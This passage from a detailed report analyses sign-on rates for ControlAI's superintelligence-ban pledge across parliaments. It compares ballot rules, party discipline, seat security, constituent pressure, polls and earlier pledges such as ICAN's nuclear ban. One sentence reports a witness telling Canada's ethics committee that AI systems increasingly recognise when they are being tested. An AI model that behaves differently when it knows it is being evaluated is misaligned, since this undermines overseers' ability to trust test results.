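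It is also unclear what the campaign told German lawmakers. Groups that lobby the Bundestag must describe their aims in a public register. An entry from January 2026, ControlAI's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), lists its aims as reducing the risks of powerful AI and building safety standards and oversight. It mentions neither extinction nor a ban, though ControlAI replaced this version within nine hours. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), registered nine days later, is much more explicit. It calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law until there is strong public approval and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The group also wants an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to license the training of powerful AI systems. The register does not show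 how many members either group asked for support, or how many declined.

### Parliaments outside the campaign

Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland would test ballot rules better than Germany, because their systems range from closed to open lists. The table shows how they elected their MEPs in 1999, according to Hix. Spain also uses closed lists for its national parliament, and Finland also uses open ones.

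| Country | Ballot | Who selected candidates | Briefings ControlAI reports in the national parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Closed | National party | None |
| Netherlands | Ordered | National party | None |
| Sweden | Open | National party | None |
| Finland | Open | National or local party, depending on the party | None |

Without a campaign in these countries, a lack of signatures would not show that any lawmaker had refused to sign. Miotti wrote in March 2026 that ControlAI planned to expand to the remaining G7 countries (France, Italy and Japan), which include none of the four countries in the table. Some lawmakers in those four countries may have signed the Future of Life Institute's call, but nobody has published a count.

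Italy and Japan could produce useful evidence sooner. Both use mixed-member systems, so ControlAI could make the same request to district and list members. As in Germany, it would have to record which members had run both in a district and on a list.

The European Parliament would be better still. A campaign that sent one text to all 720 MEPs in the same month could repeat Hix's comparison with signatures in place of votes, and wording, timing and effort would no longer differ between countries. But if 5 per cent signed, there would be only 36 names from 27 countries, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

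Such a campaign would also need to record who was unwilling to sign. In Germany, it could use *Abgeordnetenwatch*, a website that *Make your voice heard on AI Safety* recommends to German voters. The site lets anyone put a public question to any member of the Bundestag or the European Parliament, and publishes the replies alongside the questions. If someone asked every member whether they would sign, the site would show who agreed, who refused and why, and who did not answer. Some of the silent members would just be busy, but all of them would have received the request.

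### The Bloc Québécois endorsement

In Canada, more MPs joined ControlAI's campaign through a party's collective decision than through individual decisions. ControlAI launched its prohibition pledge there with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, a few days before the federal government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The tracker names only nine of the MPs and seven of the senators, which is three more senators than ControlAI's page listed in June.

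The others are presumably the Bloc MPs for whom Martin Champoux signed, according to his entry on ControlAI's page. No known public account explains how the party decided to endorse the statement. The MPs may have voted on it, the leader may have decided, or Champoux may have asked his colleagues one by one. The entry represents 21 willing signatories if all of them agreed after a discussion, but if the leader decided, it may represent only a few, along with others who did not object.

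Some Bloc MPs had shown an interest. ControlAI's representatives testified to the Canadian House of Commons committees on ethics and industry. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, asked MPs to prevent the development of superintelligence in Canada, according to a House of Commons transcript. At the ethics committee, the Bloc's Luc Thériault had the floor right after a witness warned that AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, according to openparliament.ca. His colleague Maxime Blanchette-Joncas put it to another witness that no mechanism existed to regulate superintelligence, which he distinguished from specialised AI, as ControlAI does, according to openparliament.ca. But these exchanges are evidence of interest from only two of the 21 MPs, and we can't tell from them what the others thought.

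The party has made rules about AI for all its MPs before. Le Nouvelles Hebdo's *Une utilisation malhonnête de l’IA à la Chambre des communes* reports that it formally forbade them and their assistants to write speeches with AI, and allowed its use only for research. Mario Simard, a Bloc MP, defended the ban after an analysis by The Economist concluded that AI had written 20 per cent of the words in the chamber's debates. He also wanted tighter rules for MPs from every party. The ban does not concern extinction risk, but it shows that the Bloc is used to deciding questions about AI collectively.

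None of this required a party list, since Bloc MPs are elected in single-member districts. The party has a hold over them because it can stop them from running under its name at the next election, and because they are a small, loyal group that shares a cause, Quebec's independence. This fits Hix's finding that central control of nominations can keep members in line even without a closed ballot, although no MEP in his data came from a single-member district.

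The endorsement probably carried little political risk for the party. One MP said during a debate on an AI bill that the Bloc's members "will never form the government" (openparliament.ca). Its leaders cannot reward members with cabinet posts, as the leaders of larger parties can, but they will also never have to negotiate the treaty they endorsed or explain to AI companies why Canada wants one. The governing Liberals would have had to do both, and only three of them signed.

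Without the collective entry, the Bloc would probably have contributed very few names. Outside the Bloc, 3.3 per cent of opposition MPs signed, a rate that would have produced fewer than one signature from the Bloc's 21 MPs. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, the former Bloc MP, had to sign for himself and did, which suggests that discipline does not fully explain support among the party's MPs. In Britain, all eight Green and Plaid Cymru MPs signed individually, so a small party can also be unanimous without a collective entry.

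A larger party that followed the Bloc's example could overturn any ranking of countries by sign-on rate. The SPD won 120 seats in the Bundestag in 2025. If its group authorised Mieves to sign for all of them, the German rate would rise from 0.2 to 19 per cent, well above that of either House at Westminster, even though no other German lawmaker had individually decided to sign. Equally, if the Bloc withdrew its endorsement, ControlAI would lose 21 MPs by removing one line from its page.

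## Elections, surveys and experiments: does an insecure seat deter signing?

British and Canadian MPs who have their party's nomination still have to win a district. If voters reward or punish signatures, their reaction should matter most in marginal seats, where a few hundred votes can change the result. Mayhew thought an insecure member might avoid new issues or gamble on one, so theory does not predict whether members in marginal seats would sign more or less often. British research, none of it about AI, suggests that insecure MPs make more public declarations but voters barely react when their MP acts independently.

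### Declarations from marginal seats

The closest British parallel to signing a campaign statement is the early day motion, a non-binding expression of opinion that Friends of the Earth used in its climate campaign. Kellermann (2013), in *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons*, studied which backbenchers introduce these motions. Many introduce none and a few introduce many, so he used a statistical model that estimates separately whether an MP introduces any and how many. MPs in competitive seats were more likely than those in safer seats to introduce motions, and they introduced them more often. This relationship had grown stronger over the previous 20 years.

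These results fit Mayhew's gambler better than his cautious member. Kellermann argues that motions help backbenchers build a reputation with their constituents, and he found that MPs who sponsored more motions did better at elections. But hard-working MPs probably table more motions and answer more letters, so the motions themselves may not have won the votes.

MPs who table motions also choose the subject and wording. An MP with a small majority can praise a local hospital or the town's football club without offending anyone. ControlAI's statement has a fixed text and no connection with any particular constituency. Kellermann's finding therefore shows that insecure MPs want attention, but not that they would want the attention that comes from signing this statement.

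An insecure seat may encourage MPs to make new commitments when doing so carries little risk. Before the four general elections from 2001 to 2015, male MPs were more likely to use motions to raise women's issues if their seats were vulnerable. The researchers had expected this because voters would not blame a man for staying silent but might give him credit for speaking. An MP who ignores ControlAI's request to sign also risks almost nothing. But signing can make an MP look alarmist, which is mostly not a danger for men who speak up for women's interests. Insecure MPs should therefore be more likely than secure ones to sign if that danger is small, and less likely if it is large.

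Sponsoring motions does not reliably protect an MP whose position differs from that of the constituency. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, MPs who had supported Leave in constituencies that voted Remain sponsored more motions but were more likely to lose their seats in 2017.

### Whether voters react to dissent

British voters say they like independent MPs. Campbell, Cowley and colleagues (2016) combined survey data with experiments in which people judged MPs who dissented from their party. Voters strongly preferred the dissenters, largely whether or not they agreed with them. They seem to have taken dissent as a sign of integrity. This suggests that a Labour MP who asked Burnham to back a ban his government had rejected might gain respect even from constituents who opposed the ban.

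Wagner, Vivyan and Glinitzer (2020), in *Costly Signals*, make a related argument about Austria, Britain and Germany. Voters learn something about an MP's opinions and character when the MP publicly disagrees with the party, and they should learn more when the MP seems to risk more by doing so. A member of the Bundestag who signed against the leadership's wishes might therefore impress voters more than a British backbencher would, though voters could do little to help a member on a closed list.

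Liking a dissenter in a survey is different from voting for one. Cowley and Umit (2022), in *Legislator Dissent Does Not Affect Electoral Outcomes*, looked for effects in British elections from 1997 to 2019. They compared how often each MP voted against the majority of their own party during a parliament with the MP's vote share at the next election, using 2,909 observations of MPs. They also used 67,997 observations of individual voters from a survey that began in 2010.

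Voters appeared more likely to support MPs who dissented more, but Cowley and Umit found that the association disappeared when they compared each MP with the same MP in other parliaments, and each voter with the same voter at other elections. Frequent rebels probably differ from their colleagues in other ways that win votes, such as experience. Such differences could also explain the link Kellermann found between motions and election results.

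When an MP became more rebellious by a typical amount, their vote share fell by an estimated 0.12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.1). In a constituency where 45,000 people vote, that is about 54 votes, and the largest plausible loss is about 158. Only about 1 per cent of the contests in the data had margins smaller than 0.35 per cent of the vote. The researchers ran the analysis in 136,000 different ways and found a statistically significant effect in 0.17 per cent of them, fewer than chance alone might produce.

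Most voters know little about what their MP does, and in 2019 only one in ten said they had voted for the local candidate rather than on national grounds. According to Cowley and Umit, other researchers found that even MPs' votes on Brexit had extremely limited effects on voters, and MPs seemed to know that they were largely safe from punishment.

A signature on a campaign website is far less visible than a vote on Brexit, so in Britain the expected electoral benefit (E) in the decision rule is probably close to zero, as is the part of the alarmism cost (A) that comes from voters. The rest of A comes from mockery by journalists and colleagues, which MPs in safe seats also face. There would then be little reason to expect seat safety to affect signing in either direction, unless MPs overestimate how closely voters are watching.

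The findings may not apply to the United States, where hostile advertising can tell primary voters about a position they would never have noticed.

### Members about to leave

If fear of losing an election keeps lawmakers from signing, those who will never face another one should sign more often. Political scientists have looked for a similar effect in Congress, called shirking, in which members who no longer need their constituents' votes may start voting according to their own views. Most early studies found no such change. In *Severing the Electoral Connection* (2000), Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders used a new research design and reported that departing House members did shift ideologically.

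Their result did not hold up well when Carson, Crespin and colleagues (2004), in *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress*, re-estimated the model to allow for differences between Congresses. Without that adjustment, a change in how all members voted could look like a change among those who were leaving. Some evidence of shirking remained among members running for statewide office, but the change among retiring members was no longer statistically significant. Members running for statewide office still have to please voters, and a larger number of them, so their behaviour is little evidence of how members vote when they no longer face election.

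Some evidence from state legislatures suggests that freedom from the party matters more. *Parties, Term Limits, and Representation in the U.S. States* found shirking among legislators who were leaving public office altogether, and attributed it to their no longer facing party pressure. This fits the pattern in Britain, where former ministers rebel once the party has nothing left to offer them.

Both American studies measured changes in voting, and a member who has voted the same way for 20 years may agree with their constituents. A statement about superintelligence is new and does not fit neatly on a left-right scale. Retiring members could therefore be unusually willing to sign it even if their votes on taxes and healthcare never changed.

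The British and Canadian lists cannot yet show whether an insecure seat deters signing. Neither country has to hold a general election before 2029, so most MPs have had no reason to say whether they will stand again. The Scottish and Welsh lists are more promising because ControlAI collected them before the elections of May 2026. At least one signatory, the Welsh Labour politician Lee Waters, had announced well in advance that he would stand down. Someone could compare the sign-on rates of retiring members and those seeking re-election, but no such count is known.

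### The British signatories' seats

The 44 MPs on ControlAI's May 2026 list held very different kinds of seat. Labour's Neil Duncan-Jordan won Poole in 2024 by 18 votes, one of the smallest majorities in the country. John Whitby won Derbyshire Dales by 350 and Chris Bloore won Redditch by 789. Duncan-Jordan signed even though the tiny effect that Cowley and Umit estimated, about 54 votes, would be enough to lose him the seat.

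Labour won 411 seats in 2024. Allowing for boundary changes, roughly 215 were gains and 196 were seats it already held. The gained seats were usually less safe, with much smaller majorities. Nine of the 25 Labour signatories represent gained seats: Duncan-Jordan, Whitby, Bloore, Sarah Russell, Alison Hume, Brian Leishman, Lee Barron, Andrew Ranger and Jo Platt.

| Labour MPs | Signatories ÷ MPs | Sign-on rate |
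|---|---|---|
| Seats gained in 2024 | 9 ÷ about 215 | 4.2% |
| Seats already held | 16 ÷ about 196 | 8.2% |

MPs in the seats Labour already held signed at almost twice the rate of the others, as the cautious version of Mayhew's theory predicts. The gap of four percentage points is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The three Conservative signatories also had secure seats by their party's standards. Desmond Swayne won by 5,600 votes, John Whittingdale by 6,906 and Bob Blackman by 11,680, all larger majorities than most Conservative MPs won that year. If seat security had nothing to do with signing, the chance that all three would come from the safer half of the party would be one in eight.

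Other differences between safe and marginal seats could explain these figures. Many of Labour's safest constituencies are in big cities and elect MPs from the party's left, such as John McDonnell and Kim Johnson, who often defy the leadership. Most MPs in the gained seats entered Parliament in 2024 and may still hope for a first ministerial job. They also have more reason to focus on local problems, and may have turned down ControlAI's invitations without considering the statement. However, ministers are disproportionately longer-serving MPs, who mostly sit in older Labour seats, so excluding ministers would probably widen the gap.

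An MP's temperament may matter more than the size of their majority. In July 2025 Labour suspended four MPs after a rebellion over welfare cuts, and three of them (Duncan-Jordan, Leishman and Rachael Maskell) are on ControlAI's list. Duncan-Jordan has almost no majority and Maskell has one of Labour's largest, but both are evidently willing to annoy the party.

The comparison covers 28 MPs from two parties. The other 16 signatories are a Liberal Democrat and members of smaller parties. All eight Green and Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024 signed, so their majorities cannot explain which of them did. An MP's 2024 majority is also an imperfect guide to how safe they felt when signing a year or more later. The figures give some reason to doubt that insecure Labour MPs are signing as a gamble, but they cannot show that insecurity deters MPs from signing.

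### Letters from constituents

Lawmakers may respond to constituents even if elections rarely punish them for not doing so. The political scientist Daniel Bergan tested this in New Hampshire by randomly choosing which state legislators would receive emails supporting a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such research, reports that legislators received about three emails on average, and that support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among those assigned to receive them. One of its footnotes gives 12 points instead, probably a mix-up with a later study. In a conclusion reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan called the effect "substantial" and suspected that phone calls would work better.

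Random selection is a strength of this design because the legislators who heard from constituents did not differ systematically from the others. But the experiment covered one bill in one small state, where each legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails are easy to notice.

Bergan and Rick Cole then ran a telephone experiment in Michigan, where legislators represent far more people. Legislators assigned to be called got 22, 33 or 65 calls. Bergan (2015) reports that those who received at least one call were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support the bill. More calls did not seem to strengthen the effect, and it was weaker in the group assigned 65, although that difference could easily have been due to chance.

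The effect in Michigan did not depend on how competitive the legislator's district was. If legislators listened to callers only because they feared losing, those in safe districts should have responded less. Perhaps legislators regarded answering constituents as part of the job. However, Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so a moderate difference between those in safe and competitive seats could have gone undetected.

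ControlAI's emails seem to have achieved much less. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. lgonza estimates that the British subscribers' 10,000 or so emails produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If all 10,000 had gone to MPs and been spread evenly, each MP would have received about 15, and the emails would have persuaded between 0.8 and 1.5 per cent of the Commons. The Michigan effect would have produced about 78 signatures there.

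Several differences could explain such a large gap. The American legislators had to vote on the bill or be absent, while an MP can thank a constituent for an email and do nothing. The American messages also arrived shortly before a vote, whereas ControlAI's were spread over many months and probably came mostly from places where it had many subscribers. Emails are also easier to ignore than phone calls.

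The estimate may also be too low. lgonza counts only the emails' direct effect and has no comparison group of MPs who received no emails. An email might persuade an office to accept a briefing, and the signature would then be credited to the meeting. ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you", though it has an obvious reason to encourage visitors to write.

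ControlAI could run a cheap randomised test by asking its subscribers to write to their MPs in half of Britain's constituencies, chosen at random. Three months later, it could compare how many MPs had signed in each half and check whether those in marginal seats responded more. An earlier experiment, described by LSE, used the mailing list of People's Vote, an anti-Brexit campaign, to study how to get supporters to email their MPs, so British campaigns can run such tests.

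Experiments with professional lobbyists raise the question of whether ControlAI's briefings lead MPs to sign. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, four field experiments in two state legislatures found that outreach by lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. Three lobbyists offered expertise on bills to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers then tracked which legislators cosponsored the bills or posted about them. Those bills were already moving through the legislature, so legislators may have already had positions on them. Most of the MPs ControlAI meets have barely heard of superintelligence and have more to learn from a briefing. Still, these MPs agreed to the meeting, and nobody knows how many would have signed if ControlAI had only emailed them the statement.

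### What voters think about extinction and superintelligence

If voters in Britain were far more worried about AI than voters in Germany, the gap in signatures might reflect public opinion rather than institutions. The best comparison is a poll conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 by Public First, a company separate from the American campaign network of the same name. According to a Ukrainian account, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати (2026)*, the poll surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including all four where ControlAI briefs lawmakers, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

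In a survey reported in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, support for pausing AI development ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Respondents could choose a pause, on the grounds that the technology is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, or continued development for its significant benefits. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, with the figure close to two-thirds in Britain, Canada and the United States.

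The British House of Commons has a sign-on rate more than 30 times that of the Bundestag, and a six-point difference in public support for a pause cannot explain that gap. Opinion in Canada and the United States was also close to opinion in Britain, so the main cause of the differences in signatures must be something else, whether the campaigns, the institutions or lawmakers' own beliefs.

Other polls in Britain found majorities for strict rules, although the size of the majority depended on the proposal.

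- **YouGov, early 2025, for ControlAI:** 60 per cent of 2,344 adults favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, was the first to report the poll, and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarises the figures.
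- **Opinium, September 2026, for LBC:** 69 per cent of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6 per cent wanted less. On the most powerful systems, 37 per cent wanted a pause until stronger safeguards were in place and 18 per cent wanted development to stop altogether, as LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports.

The two results on halting development are similar only if the 37 and 18 per cent are added together to make 55, and only the 18 per cent chose something as strong as a permanent ban. The YouGov question let people support a ban without asking them to choose between a pause and a complete stop. A campaign that commissions a poll can also choose the wording, though polls for two news organisations pointed the same way. Both news polls followed weeks of alarming news about AI, so the answers may be less firm than they look.

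Agreeing with a proposal in a survey takes a few seconds and has no consequences for the respondent. In another survey, British adults had to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons. That survey predates the events of 2026, and the figure for AI would probably be higher now. Still, the result suggests that many of those who call the risk "moderate" when a pollster raises it do not otherwise think about it much.

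Signing could win an MP very few votes even if most voters support a ban. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters favour a ban, 5 per cent of those learn that their MP has signed, and one in ten of that group changes their vote as a result. These shares are invented, and the last two are probably too high. The MP would gain 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.3 per cent of the vote, or 135 votes out of 45,000. Only a handful of British MPs won by less than that in 2024. Opponents of a ban would cancel out some of the gain.

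Polls can still encourage lawmakers to sign. An MP who learns at a briefing that a majority wants strict rules may worry less about looking ridiculous. In that case the polls reduce the penalty for seeming alarmist (A) without adding much to the electoral benefit (E). In the United States, public opinion may be less reassuring to Republicans. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 per cent wanted to pause development and 40 per cent wanted it to continue, and nearly half said the country should not fall behind others even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

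### What lawmakers think

No known published survey has asked legislators how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction. The closest is Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), for which YouGov polled a representative sample of just over 100 British MPs. Of these, 44 per cent were optimistic about AI, and 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. The second figure fits García Martínez's later impression that few of the parliamentarians she met knew the subject well.

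The MPs worried mostly about ordinary uses of AI. According to DIGIT, 67 per cent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 per cent with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. With around 100 respondents, either figure could be off by nearly ten points. The survey is also out of date, because more than half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to the Commons.

Without such data, researchers cannot tell a parliament whose members are unconvinced from one whose members are convinced but afraid to say so. An anonymous survey could distinguish them. Suppose a fifth of British MPs and a fifth of Bundestag members privately considered extinction a serious risk. The near absence of German signatures would then have to come from the weaker campaign or from something that stops convinced members signing, such as party discipline. If only one in a hundred Bundestag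 members held that view, institutions could explain little of that absence. Researchers could also ask members whether they have ever refused to sign a statement they agreed with, and how safe they consider their own seats, which is a better measure of insecurity than a majority won years earlier.

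## Tests of other explanations: earlier pledges and the events of autumn 2026

Nobody has yet asked lawmakers in private what they think about extinction risk, so researchers can only estimate the effect of institutions through comparisons that hold other causes constant. They can compare support for the same pledge across many parliaments. If a parliament's rules determine how readily its members sign, parliaments with few AI signatures should also have few signatures on other pledges. Researchers can also study one parliament as the news changes, as it did in September 2026, when a run of AI incidents and a researcher's resignation alarmed politicians in several countries. The rules stayed the same that month, so any change in lawmakers' behaviour had another cause.

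### The nuclear ban pledge

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, has a parliamentary pledge in which lawmakers promise "to work for the signature and ratification" of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by their own countries. Countries adopted the treaty at the United Nations in July 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. Like ControlAI's Canadian text, the pledge calls for an international ban on something that could kill people on a huge scale, and it is just as easy to join. ICAN says that a lawmaker only has to send an email from an official account, and that more than 1,600 elected officials worldwide have taken the pledge.

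The wording is nearly the same everywhere, which removes one of the main difficulties with the AI counts, but the dates still differ. ICAN Australia lists current members, while the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) publishes an undated British list whose names match the parliaments of about 2020. The German figure comes from Pressenza, a news agency that covers peace campaigns, and dates from about autumn 2019. A speech in the Senate of Canada's *Senators’ Statements — Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) gives the number of senators, and the campaign group NuclearBan.US lists the members of Congress.

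| Chamber | Date of nuclear count | Nuclear signatories ÷ members | Nuclear rate | AI rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | About 2020 | 72 ÷ 129 | 55.8% | 12.4% |
| Australian House of Representatives | 2025 or later | 82 ÷ 150 | 54.7% | No campaign |
| Australian Senate | 2025 or later | 33 ÷ 76 | 43.4% | No campaign |
| Canadian Senate | November 2024 | Over 40 ÷ 105 | Over 38% | 3.8% |
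| German Bundestag | About autumn 2019 | 166 ÷ 709 | 23.4% | 0.2% |
| British House of Commons | About 2020 | 56 ÷ 650 | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| US House of Representatives | 2023 or later | 8 ÷ 435 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| House of Lords | About 2020 | 3 ÷ about 800 | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| US Senate | 2023 or later | 0 ÷ 100 | 0% | 0% |

The American total excludes a ninth signatory, Eleanor Holmes Norton, because, as a delegate, she cannot vote on bills. There is no separate count for the Canadian House of Commons. ICAN's *This is how we're making nuclear weapons an election issue* counts more than 60 MPs and senators as signatories in September 2021, or about 14 per cent of the two chambers combined.

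If the rules were decisive, the last two columns would rank the chambers in roughly the same order. For the six national chambers with both figures, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That positive correlation depends on the two American chambers, which are near the bottom of both rankings. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.6, so chambers that ranked higher on the nuclear pledge tended to rank lower on AI statements. Six chambers are far too few for either figure to be reliable, but they give little support to the idea that some parliaments are better places to collect signatures.

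The Bundestag's position changes the most. Nearly a quarter of its members had signed the nuclear pledge by 2019, when parties already controlled the lists and their groups voted together. The Greens and the Left, both critics of nuclear weapons, had won 136 seats in 2017, so at least about 30 of the 166 signatories came from other parties. Most of these were presumably Social Democrats, whose party belonged to a government that would not join the treaty. Their leaders do not seem to have objected. Malu Dreyer, then one of the party's two acting chairs, had led the effort to get Rhineland-Palatinate to endorse the treaty, although the state, which she governed, hosts about 20 American nuclear weapons. Twenty-five members of the Bundestag also set up a cross-party group to work for the ban.

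German institutions therefore do not prevent lawmakers from signing in large numbers, even against their government's policy, but they may still make signing depend on a party's views. In 2021, more than 600 German members of federal, state and European parliaments had signed, over 250 of them Greens, according to *Offene Briefe an SPD und Grüne*, an appeal by Darmstädter Signal, an association of soldiers critical of German defence policy.

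Over 38 per cent of Canadian senators signed, but under 1 per cent of peers did, even counting the two that ICAN's *United Kingdom* adds to CND's three. Both chambers are appointed, so freedom from elections cannot explain both results. How the campaigns reached members may explain the difference. CND asks its readers to contact their "local parliamentarians", but peers have no constituents. In Ottawa, senators tried to persuade each other. The senator who gave the 2024 figure had held a seminar on nuclear disarmament that day with two physician colleagues, and in her speech she urged others to attend the next meeting on the treaty.

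### Parties and the nuclear pledge

Party policy explains much of the British figure. Of the 56 MPs on CND's list, 34 belonged to the Scottish National Party (SNP), which wants to remove Britain's nuclear submarines from their base in Scotland. About 71 per cent of the SNP MPs elected in 2019 signed, as did all four Plaid Cymru MPs and the only Green. Labour supplied the other 17 signatories, about 8 per cent of its MPs, and no Conservative or Liberal Democrat MPs signed. Without the SNP, the share of MPs who signed falls from 8.6 to 3.7 per cent.

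In the Scottish Parliament, 62 of the signatories belonged to the SNP, which had won 63 seats in 2016. They included the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, and other ministers. Collective responsibility allowed them to sign because the Scottish government supported the treaty, but it prevented British ministers at Westminster from signing because their government did not.

Australia offers a better test of list voting, because voters elect the same party's members to two chambers in different ways. Lower-house members represent single districts, while senators run in statewide groups. Voters can rank the Senate candidates themselves, but most accept the order their party has chosen. Among Labor members, 71 of 94 in the lower house signed (76 per cent), as did 20 of 29 in the Senate (69 per cent). Two more Senate signatures would make the rates about equal. All 11 Greens in the two chambers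 signed, while ICAN Australia lists no current member of the conservative Liberal or National parties. Whether the party wanted its members to sign evidently mattered far more than how voters elected them.

The Australian list also includes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and much of his cabinet. Many of them probably signed in opposition, so their signatures are not evidence that ministers felt free to sign. A signature may also commit a lawmaker to little. Albanese took office in 2022, and three years later his government had still not joined the treaty that he and most of his party's members had promised to work for.

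Some lawmakers may be more willing than others to put their names to a cause. Of the 56 MPs on CND's list, 21 won seats again in 2024. At least four of those 21 (19 per cent) later signed ControlAI's statement, compared with 6.8 per cent of all MPs. The four, Alex Sobel, Rachael Maskell, Ben Lake and Liz Saville Roberts, come from parties and factions that were already more likely to sign, so a general willingness to sign may not fully explain the difference.

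### Alliance policy

The nuclear signatures correlate more closely with a country's military position than with its electoral system. The next table combines both chambers, except in Germany, whose upper house consists of state governments.

| Country | Military position | Share of parliament that signed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Owns nuclear weapons | 1.5% |
| Britain | Owns nuclear weapons | About 4% |
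| Canada | In NATO, no weapons of its own | About 14% |
| Germany | In NATO, no weapons of its own | 23.4% |
| Australia | Outside NATO, relies on American protection | 50.9% |

If the five countries were in random order, this pattern would occur once in 30 tries. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because someone who saw the rates first could have grouped the countries differently.

The governments themselves cite their alliance as a reason not to join the treaty. The German Federal Foreign Office said in 2022 that the treaty's bans conflict with NATO members' obligations to each other, and that this was why no member had joined. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' policies, quotes a similar Canadian statement that several provisions are "incompatible with our NATO commitments". A lawmaker from a governing party who signs is therefore asking ministers to reverse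 a policy they share with their allies, which should raise the party penalty (L) in the decision rule.

Italy is a partial exception. It belongs to NATO and hosts American nuclear weapons, but the pledge had broad support there, and its parliament told the government to "explore" joining the treaty within its alliance commitments, according to a second Pressenza report. ICAN's Leo Hoffmann-Axthelm argued that the treaty and those commitments were not inherently contradictory, and Pressenza notes that NATO had let members opt out of particular policies before. A government's obligations are more flexible than ministers make them sound, and lawmakers do not have to accept the ministers' account.

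Public opinion does not explain the number of signatures either. In a 2021 poll for CND, 59 per cent of Britons wanted their country to join the nuclear ban treaty and 19 per cent were opposed, but only 8.6 per cent of MPs had signed the pledge to support it. A similar share of MPs have signed ControlAI's statement, and public support for strict AI rules is also similar, so it is not unusual for a popular proposal to attract few signatures at Westminster.

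AI policy has no equivalent of NATO, but governments may protect their leading AI companies as they protect their weapons. If so, lawmakers should be least likely to sign in countries with the most to lose. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, fits this pattern, but Britain does not. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and Germany has no company of that importance, yet the House of Commons has a far higher AI sign-on rate than the Bundestag. Ted Lieu, the only member of Congress to sign the 2023 statement, represents a district in California, which has more of the industry than any other state. One lawmaker proves little, but his signature shows that having AI companies nearby does not always deter lawmakers from signing.

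### Mass signing in Congress

American lawmakers have signed another pledge, the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, in large numbers. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative campaign group, created it in 1985 to get politicians to promise in writing to oppose tax increases. The group's *Mark Teixeira Makes No New Taxes Promise to Texas Voters* reports 192 signatories in the House and 42 in the Senate, or 44 per cent of Congress and, by the group's own figures, 88 per cent of Republican members. No Democrat in Congress has signed.

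A July 2026 copy of the pledge database kept by Americans for Tax Reform gives slightly higher totals, 194 and 44, possibly because it lists candidates as well as sitting members. By either count, members of Congress signed this pledge at more than six times the rate at which British MPs signed ControlAI's statement. Frequent elections, primaries and expensive campaigns therefore do not make American lawmakers unwilling to sign pledges in general.

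The same institutions can have the opposite effect when a party's voters and donors want lawmakers to sign. Ronald Reagan urged every candidate to sign the tax pledge and campaigned for those who did. The pledge database has a section for non-signers, so a challenger in a Republican primary can easily check whether the incumbent has refused. Refusing to sign then carries the risk that signing would carry in other settings. A super PAC that frightens members away from signing an AI statement could also frighten them into signing one if its donors wanted that.

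Most Republicans already oppose higher taxes, and many would have signed without any pressure. The split between 88 per cent and zero is still surprising in theory, because tight control by leaders should be what makes nearly everyone or nearly no one in a party sign, and American leaders have less control over nominations than almost any others. Primary voters and donors seem able to produce the same uniformity without party leaders.

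The tax campaign has had more than 40 years to collect signatures, and it asks people while they are still candidates. A candidate wants publicity and has no record in office to protect. ControlAI's published accounts mostly describe approaches to sitting lawmakers. A campaign that asked every candidate in an open primary the same question might get more American signatures without any change in the rules.

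### British campaigns under the same rules

The range is also wide within a single chamber. The next table uses figures lgonza collected for three earlier British campaigns. ControlAI's number is about half of the 93 Westminster supporters it had in May 2026.

| Campaign and year it began | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask, 2005 | A motion for a climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
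| People's Pledge, 2011 | A referendum on membership of the European Union | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | The Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| ControlAI, 2024 | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |

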